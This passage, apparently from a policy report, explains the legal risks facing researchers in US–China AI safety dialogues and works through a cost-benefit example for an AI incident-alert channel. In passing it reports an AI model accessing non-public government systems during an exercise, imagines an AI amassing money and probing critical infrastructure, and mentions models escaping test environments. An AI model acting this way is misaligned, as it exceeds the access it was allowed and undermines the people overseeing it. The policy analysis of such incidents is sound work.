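### Enforcement since 2025

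On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". In the same memorandum, quoted on the website FARA.us, she told the department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement and public guidance. King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) noted that, read literally, this limit might rule out criminal charges for operations that feed information into the United States rather than taking it out. That would rule out charges for most of what scientific dialogues are accused of. But another attorney general could withdraw the policy and prosecute people for what they did while it was in force.

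The administration has since shown more interest in the law. According to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*, a September 2025 presidential memorandum made nongovernmental organizations and Americans with close foreign ties a priority. FARA.us also reported that a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, of FARA offenses in May 2026.

The department also revived its proposed regulations in August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche was sworn in as attorney general. It announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" the 2025 proposals. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reported that the notice gave no date. One proposal would change the exemption for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest so that the department weighs foreign interests against domestic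 ones. Morrison Foerster found that the department was already doing this in some advisory opinions.

On September 16, 2026, the department publicly warned citizens and noncitizens that acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power could lead to prison. Two days earlier, Trump had written of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China. Klippenstein (2026) concluded in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that the department was threatening ordinary critics of AI. But the warning did not mention AI or name anyone, as Hampton (2026) pointed out in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors'*. It applied to agents, not to everyone whose opinions suit Beijing, though its timing would still worry a scientist who had just come home from China.

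### Section 951 and the Logan Act

Another law, 18 U.S.C. 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the attorney general. It applies even when the activity isn't political, and it has no academic exemption. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that these cases usually involve secret work, such as gathering information or obtaining technology, and that registering under FARA counts as notice. Jun Wei Yeo, who bought reports from Americans for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty under this law. *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues* (Pickard, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury convicted Lu Jianwang, an American citizen who had run an unofficial Chinese police station in New York. Prosecutors have also used the law against covert publicity. Mondaq describes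 a defendant named Wang who admitted that some content on her website had appeared at Beijing's direction.

Critics of private diplomacy more often mention the Logan Act, which Congress passed in 1799 after George Logan went to Paris privately to try to prevent a war. It forbids American citizens to deal with a foreign government without US government authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. An American who privately urges a Chinese official to change Beijing's position on AI might fall within this wording. But prosecutors have obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. A modern prosecution would also face serious objections based on free speech and the law's vagueness. Accusers find the act useful mainly because they can call a conversation a crime without identifying any payment, secret or instruction.

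### When a conversation is an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. Describing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Beijing is an export, and describing it to a Chinese citizen in Boston is usually a "deemed export" to China, unless she is a US permanent resident or has certain protected status. Showing her a document or letting her inspect equipment can also count.

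Two exclusions protect most scientific discussion. The rules do not apply to unclassified technology that someone has published, and presenting it at a conference open to the public counts as publishing. They also do not apply to the results of fundamental research, meaning those that researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

The fundamental research rule goes back to the dispute over Soviet access to American universities. After Dale Corson's panel recommended keeping most campus research open, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. It directed agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification when national security required control. The directive is executive policy, so participants rely mainly on the export regulations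 that adopt its principle.

Track two meetings do not fit these exclusions neatly. A closed meeting under the Chatham House Rule is not open to the public, so presenting a result there does not publish it. The convener can solve this by posting the slides online beforehand. Otherwise, the speaker needs to be sure that the work counts as fundamental research. Work done with a company's confidential model may not qualify, especially if the company can stop the speaker from publishing it.

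Even then, she may not need a license, because much technical information about AI falls into the least restricted category. The recipient matters more, since Americans generally need a license to send even ordinary controlled items to foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had worked with the organizers of the IDAIS meeting in Beijing a year earlier. Americans may still discuss published work with the academy's staff, but they should check whether they need a license before sharing anything else.

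Washington came close to controlling AI models directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Models with published weights were exempt. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It has also acted informally: the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials had pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Although this was pressure on one company and not a general export rule, it shows that a convener cannot predict from the regulations alone what officials will object to.

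### Sanctions

The United States has no general ban on dealing with China, so sanctions affect a dialogue mainly when they name a particular participant, institution or donor. Americans may not pay a sanctioned person's airfare, accept money from them or, in most cases, provide them with services, which can include expert advice. A convener should check participants and funders against the Treasury Department's sanctions list, and do the same for any replacement speaker.

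Dialogues with Iran face broader restrictions. Congress exempted "informational materials" from most sanctions in 1988. But in 2003 the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes journals, that editing papers by Iranian authors could require a license. In April 2004 the Treasury accepted that the institute could review and edit such papers normally, and that December, after publishers had sued, it issued a general license for publishing. Treasury rules also allow some conferences with people from Iran, but mainly public ones, so a private AI dialogue might need its own license.

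### Britain's register

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 1, 2025, is narrower than FARA in one way. Its political influence tier, which covers every foreign country, applies only when a foreign power directs someone to influence British politics. "Foreign power" includes governments, their agencies and ruling parties, but not every foreign company or university. Under the official guidance, a request counts as direction only if something such as a contract, a payment or a threat backs it, and funding alone does not count.

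An enhanced tier covers almost any activity in Britain directed by a listed state or a body it controls. When the scheme began, it listed Russia and Iran but not China. Ministers can add countries with Parliament's approval, so a British convener should check the list before each meeting.

| Law | Whose direction matters | What it covers | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FARA** | Any foreign government, party, organization or person abroad | Political work, publicity, money or representation in the US | 5 years |
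| **Section 951** | A foreign government or official | Any act in the US without notice, with narrow exceptions | 10 years |
| **Logan Act** | None needed | Unauthorized contact with a foreign government about a dispute | 3 years |
| **UK political tier** | Any foreign power | Political influence in the UK | 2 years |
| **UK enhanced tier** | A listed state or a body it controls | Almost any activity in the UK | 5 years |

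British export controls also exempt public information and "basic scientific research", but they define such research more narrowly than American rules do. A test of a commercial AI model might not qualify, because it has a practical aim. Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so a conversation in London is less likely than one in Boston to need a license.

### A professor goes to Beijing

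Suppose an American professor accepts airfare and a hotel room from a Chinese university. At a closed meeting there, she describes unpublished results from tests of an AI model. A month later, she briefs a US senator.

A foreign university is a foreign principal, but accepting its travel money does not make a researcher a foreign agent if she has not agreed to do anything for it in the United States. Her status could change if the university expects her, for instance, to write an article or arrange meetings in Washington. She also needs to check that the university is not under sanctions. If she has a federal grant, she may have to disclose the trip to her own university or the funder. She should disclose it even if the rules seem unclear, because several cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that ended in 2022, concerned undisclosed foreign ties rather than stolen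 secrets.

Export controls determine whether the researcher may share her test results. If the results come from her own university research and she is free to publish them and intends to, the rules probably do not apply, even before the paper comes out. If a company gave her early access to its model in return for control over what she publishes, she may need a license to share them, particularly if her host is on the Entity List. Sharing them could also break her contract with the company. Details of how a model helped someone work with a dangerous pathogen need separate review, because export rules also control some biological technology. FARA does not apply to this conversation, because it takes place outside the United States and is not aimed at Americans.

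The briefing is political activity, since she hopes to influence the senator, but it matters under FARA only if she does it for the university. If the senator's office invited her, or she decided on her own that the senator should know what she had heard, she is exercising her rights as a citizen. The Logan Act does not apply because she is talking to her own government.

Her position is much weaker if the hosts asked her to see this particular senator, gave her points to make and wanted to know how he reacted. Together with the free trip, these facts would be substantial evidence that she was their agent, and the academic exemption would not help her. If the request came from a Chinese ministry through the university, prosecutors might also consider section 951. A British professor who briefed a member of Parliament on the same ministry's behalf would have 28 days to register.

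The law is least clear about the cases in between, such as a host who says over dinner, "I hope you will tell people in Washington about this." Most scientists would take this as a pleasantry, and the 2020 guidance supports that reading. The professor can strengthen her position by disclosing the source of her travel funding to the senator, separating what her hosts said from what she thinks, and keeping her notes. She should not send the hosts an account of the senator's private remarks.

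### Legal and still ruinous

In 2022 Sue Mi Terry, a think-tank expert on Korea who had worked for the CIA and the White House, gave a South Korean intelligence officer her notes from an off-the-record meeting with Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Prosecutors charged her under FARA in July 2024. They said her handlers had also bought her luxury goods and put about $37,000 into an account she controlled at her think tank, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA and White House Official Sue Mi Terry Arrested*. The Knight Institute's *United States v. Terry* describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that FARA was so broad and vague that it could cover many journalists and nonprofits with foreign connections.

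In October 2026, weeks before the trial, prosecutors agreed to suspend the case and drop it after a year if Terry stayed out of trouble. ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) reported that she admitted sharing the notes and accepting gifts worth about $9,245 but maintained her innocence. The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026) added that she had accepted limits on travel and contacts. Her conduct was far more compromising than an ordinary track-two visit, but she spent more than two years under indictment for helping an American ally, and no court decided whether she had committed a crime.

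An acquittal may not restore a reputation either. W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black American scholar, chaired the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. In 1951 prosecutors charged him and four other officers with failing to register under FARA. The judge acquitted them that November because the government had not shown that the center was acting for a foreign principal. Many institutions that had once welcomed Du Bois, by then 83, stopped inviting him. The State Department then denied him a passport for years, so he could not attend meetings abroad.

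Registering under FARA as a precaution would remove most of a scientist's legal risk under the statute, but it would also put her name on a public list of foreign agents, which an opponent could quote without explaining why she was there. Registration makes sense for someone who actually works for a foreign principal. An independent scholar would benefit more from a written advisory opinion that she need not register, though to request one she would have to describe her plans to the Justice Department, which might later investigate her.

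People who are falsely accused can sometimes sue. Hampton reported that Kevin O'Leary called opponents of his Utah data center agents of China and later conceded that he had "no evidence", and that two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debates and hearings. If a senator calls a scientist a foreign agent during a hearing, she can reply in public but cannot sue him over the remark.

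## Weighing a proposed AI dialogue: a worked example

Suppose a university wants to bring ten American and ten Chinese researchers together twice a year for three years. The researchers would propose which kinds of AI incident should trigger an alert on the channel the two governments announced in September 2026. A lawmaker who distrusts China and a scientist who fears AI could argue about this plan for hours without finding out where they disagree. They would find out sooner if they put the possible benefits and harms on one scale, even with rough numbers.

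### What the governments have left open

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the incident channel in one sentence and did not define "incident". A few days earlier, Lim and Kok (2026) had reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, which could mean anything from a stolen model to a power cut.

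In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which listed what the two governments still had to agree on: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Someone involved on the Chinese side said the two countries planned to take up specifics in November because time had been very short in September.

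They have settled little in public since then. On November 10 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level conversations had taken place but were "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes noted that staffing and thresholds were still unannounced. Trump and Xi met on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship rather than for AI, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A caption on Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24, still gave November as the date of the next round. By early December neither government seems to have announced that the round had taken place.

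Officials may have already agreed on a list of triggers in private, in which case the group would be wasting its time. Before raising any money, the convener should ask someone in each government whether such a list exists.

Staffing is just as unclear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that the 2024 Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House ran it, and that neither government had since given one institution both the technical skill and the authority to handle frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva, including its internet regulator and its science ministry, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson*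 (2024). An alert could easily reach an official who cannot tell a dangerous failure from a routine one. The researchers could not choose who is on duty, but they could write down what that official needs to know and whom he must be able to reach at an AI company at night.

### Cases for the group to argue about

The researchers could start with an incident that is already public. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If Washington and Beijing told each other only about incidents that caused serious damage, Washington would not have needed to report this one. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, officials there might well have taken it for an American cyberattack, and a call within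 hours could have prevented retaliation. So whose computers a model enters may matter more than how much harm it does. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, worries about incidents being mistaken for attacks in this way because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other.

An article in Lawfare offers two harder, imaginary cases. In one, an American military system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI from a third country's leading laboratory is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. An alert about somebody else's model would be valuable, but it could reveal how Chinese intelligence learned of it. The group would have to ask whether a government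 could send a useful warning without explaining its source.

Working through such cases together fits what some Chinese specialists want. One scholar quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested scenario exercises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents.

### The rule and its four terms

An American official could use a simple rule to decide whether to support the plan:

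*Go ahead if the expected reduction in harm, plus what the American side learns, is greater than the expected loss from leaks plus the expected damage from a scandal.*

An expected gain or loss is the size of the gain or loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million.

The *expected reduction in harm* depends on three guesses: how likely the group is to improve the rules of the channel, how much the improved rules would reduce the chance of a dangerous misunderstanding, and how much harm such a misunderstanding would cause. The first guess should leave out improvements the governments would have made anyway.

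*What the American side learns* is worth roughly what the US government would pay to get the same knowledge another way. Knowing which AI failures Chinese specialists would mistake for an attack could be useful even if the governments ignored every proposal.

The *expected loss from leaks* covers protected information that participants give away, including in conversations after the sessions. The *expected damage from a scandal* covers the consequences of a serious accusation that catches on, true or not: investigations, canceled exchanges, researchers leaving the field, and politicians distancing themselves from the alert channel.

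A Chinese official would have to weigh the dialogue separately, since a leak that hurts the United States might help China. The plan needs both governments to expect a net benefit. The cost of the meetings hardly affects either assessment, because travel and staff would probably come to a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Every number in this calculation is invented. The numbers show how the rule works and are not estimates of the real risks.

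This example assumes that the researchers discuss only published material. It also assumes a 10% chance that one government will mistake an AI accident for an attack over the next ten years, which good alert rules would lower to 9%. Such a mistake would cost the United States $100 billion in retaliation, disrupted trade and emergency spending. If the group has a 4% chance of getting these rules adopted, the expected reduction in harm is 4% of 1% of $100 billion, or $40 million.

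The Americans learn things worth $5 million. A 1% chance of a leak that costs $300 million is an expected loss of $3 million, and a 10% chance of a scandal that does $100 million of damage is an expected loss of $10 million. The benefits total $45 million and the expected harms total $13 million, so the plan passes by $32 million.

That result means little unless we know how wrong the guesses could be. The table gives the point at which each guess, changed on its own, would reduce the plan's estimated value to zero.

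| Invented guess | Starting value | Value at which the plan only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group improves the channel's rules | 4% | 0.8% |
| Cut in the chance of a misunderstanding | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Cost of a misunderstanding | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Value of what the Americans learn | $5 million | None (the plan passes even at zero) |
| Chance of a damaging leak | 1% | About 12% |
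| Chance of a scandal | 10% | 42% |

The chance of a leak could rise more than tenfold before the plan failed, so spying is probably the wrong thing to argue about for a dialogue about published material. The expected reduction in harm is much less certain because it is the product of three guesses. If each is half as large as assumed, the reduction falls from $40 million to $5 million, and the plan fails by $3 million.

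The most important of the three is whether anyone in government will use the work. Even the missile defense talks of the 1960s left little direct evidence that scientists had changed policy, so 4% may be too high for twenty researchers whom no official has asked for help. A convener could improve the odds more by finding one official on each side who wants the proposals in time for a particular meeting than by adding another security briefing.

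A scandal is the next most likely reason for the plan to fail. A 42% chance of one would not be absurd for an event like the Sanders panel, with a senator as host and a bill on data centers in the background. A meeting of scientists on a university campus would probably attract less attention. A scandal could also reduce the plan's benefits, because officials might refuse to consider the proposals after an accusation. If every scandal eliminated the entire reduction in harm, the expected value of that reduction would be $36 million instead of $40 million, and the plan would still pass.

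### Three designs

The same twenty people could learn more from each other if they shared more. Suppose they considered three versions of the plan, again with invented numbers, in millions of dollars:

| | Published material only | Unpublished test results | Visits to company laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of improving the rules | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| **Expected reduction in harm** | 40 | 60 | 70 |
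| **What the Americans learn** | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| **Expected loss from leaks** | 3 (1% of 300) | 30 (10% of 300) | 150 (15% of 1,000) |
| **Expected damage from a scandal** | 10 (10% of 100) | 20 (20% of 100) | 60 (40% of 150) |
| **Result** | +32 | +25 | −110 |

*Published material* is safe, but it mostly covers incidents that companies chose to disclose or could not hide, so the researchers would know very little about near misses. Suppose they proposed an alert whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. Nobody can tell from press releases how often this happens. If it has happened twice, the alert might work well, but if it happens every week inside large companies, officials would soon stop reading the alerts.

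*Unpublished test results* could answer that question, so this design has a better chance of producing rules that officials would adopt. A leak is also much more likely, because a result that shows how often a model escapes may also show how the developer tests it or what its safeguards miss. On the invented numbers, this design comes out slightly behind published material, but the guesses are far too rough for a $7 million gap to be meaningful.

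Changing the procedure matters more here than choosing between the two. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. A company could release the number of escapes per thousand test runs, without the tests themselves, and check the slide before the meeting. If this cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 3% and changed nothing else, the result would rise from $25 million to $46 million, the highest of any version.

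American participants have a further problem with test results. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models are so good at hacking that the government should examine them before release. Asia Society explains that its benchmark is secret because publishing it could reveal something about American cyber operations. A participant who knew the benchmark might give part of it away just by objecting that a proposed limit was too low. The convener should leave out anyone who knows the benchmark, and the group should define incidents by what a model did and whose systems it affected, not by how capable it is.

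*Visits to company laboratories* add little to this task. The Americans would learn more about Chinese companies, and the researchers might see how quickly staff notice a failure, but nobody needs to visit a laboratory to decide what warrants a phone call. The visits would put Chinese researchers near engineers who know an unreleased model well, and would revive the objection raised in 1999 to Chinese visitors at American weapons laboratories. If the leak guesses were ten times too high, the expected loss would fall to $15 million and the visits would pass by a margin of $25 million. A supporter of visits therefore has to argue convincingly that the leak guesses are too high, while a supporter of the published-material design mainly has to show that someone will read the proposals.

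### Objections to the arithmetic

The probabilities are guesses, and experience with older hotlines won't improve them much. Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. Defense officials reportedly used the military link to reassure China during a war scare in 2020, but Lawfare points out that most such communications are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines. The effect of twenty people advising on a new hotline is even harder to estimate. Precise-looking numbers could also make the plan look better than it is, particularly if the convener chooses them.

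The worst outcomes are unlikely and nearly impossible to price, so either side can win the argument by imagining a large enough disaster. A supporter can assume that one misunderstanding in a thousand leads to a war costing $100 trillion, which doubles the expected reduction in harm. An opponent can assume a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a leak that costs the United States its lead in AI, price that loss at $10 trillion, and add $1 billion to the expected loss.

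The convener would do better to ask how the disaster would happen. If it depends on an engineer who knows an unreleased training method, the convener should keep that engineer out of the meetings rather than try to estimate how much harm he might do by talking.

The harms and benefits also fall on different people. If better rules prevent a crisis, hundreds of millions of people gain a little safety. If the meetings cause a scandal, a few participants may lose their careers, and American scientists of Chinese descent are probably the most exposed. Chinese participants risk an investigation under a vaguely worded espionage law. A company would bear most of the loss from a leak about its models. Even if the dialogue does more good than harm overall, that does not compensate those who are harmed. The convener can at least warn participants honestly about the risks, pay for legal advice, let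 anyone withdraw without explanation, and give each company a veto over material about its own systems.

These objections are good reasons not to let a spreadsheet make the decision, but two people can still use the arithmetic to find out what they disagree about. If a security officer thinks the chance of a leak is 5% and the convener thinks it is 1%, they don't need to resolve the difference, because the published-material version passes either way. If the officer thinks no official will ever use the proposals, the convener has to answer that objection with something other than laptop security. Someone who opposes the plan whatever the numbers has a different objection, perhaps that Americans should not give a Chinese institution the prestige of a joint project. That view is legitimate, and better security will not change it.

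### Questions for the convener

A skeptical lawmaker or security officer should ask for specific answers, preferably in writing:

- Which official in each government has asked for the proposals or agreed to read them, and what decision are they for?

- Have the two governments already chosen their triggers in private? How did the convener check?

- Which participants hold a security clearance, have seen the classified benchmark, or have worked on an unreleased model in the past two years?

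- Who pays for each side's travel, and has any funder or host asked for something in return?

- Who checks unpublished material before a meeting, and can that person stop it from going in?

- What did the Americans learn last time that they could not have read beforehand, and what did they tell the Chinese participants that was new?

- Has anyone received an offer of paid work, a free trip or an unusual request since the last meeting? To whom did they report it?

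- Would the convener be comfortable if the guest list and agenda appeared in a newspaper tomorrow? If not, what would need to change?

The case for a dialogue's benefit is weak if the convener cannot answer the question about officials. The convener should not hold the meeting until they can answer the questions about access, money and approaches, because without those answers the case for its safety is weak.

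### When to suspend the talks

The organizers should agree on reasons to suspend the talks before the first meeting, and let either side's convener act on them alone. If they make up the reasons during a scandal, a suspension will look like a confession and a decision to continue will look like stubbornness. They should stop, at least temporarily, if:

- a participant or staff member has hidden foreign payments or instructions that bear on the talks;

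- someone connected with the meetings asks for protected information or offers a participant money for it, and the institution responsible cannot give a convincing explanation;

- either government detains, threatens or punishes a participant because of the talks;

- participants discover that protected material has leaked and do not yet know how;

- the Chinese or American institution sends people without relevant knowledge to two meetings in a row, or contributes nothing of its own;

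- a real AI incident causes a crisis between the two governments. The researchers might then confuse matters by passing messages that officials mistake for government positions.

The group should also close if the governments publish workable triggers of their own, since it would have nothing left to do.

Neither a hostile editorial nor a new trade dispute should be enough to stop the meetings. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported the day after the Shenzhen meeting that new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the truce between the two countries. If the researchers suspended their work over every such dispute, they would rarely meet, and they would not be talking when a misunderstanding was most likely.

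Each suspension should have a deadline, as the Pacific Forum's did. For the AI group, 90 days would usually be enough to check an allegation, consult both governments and either set a new date or return the remaining money.
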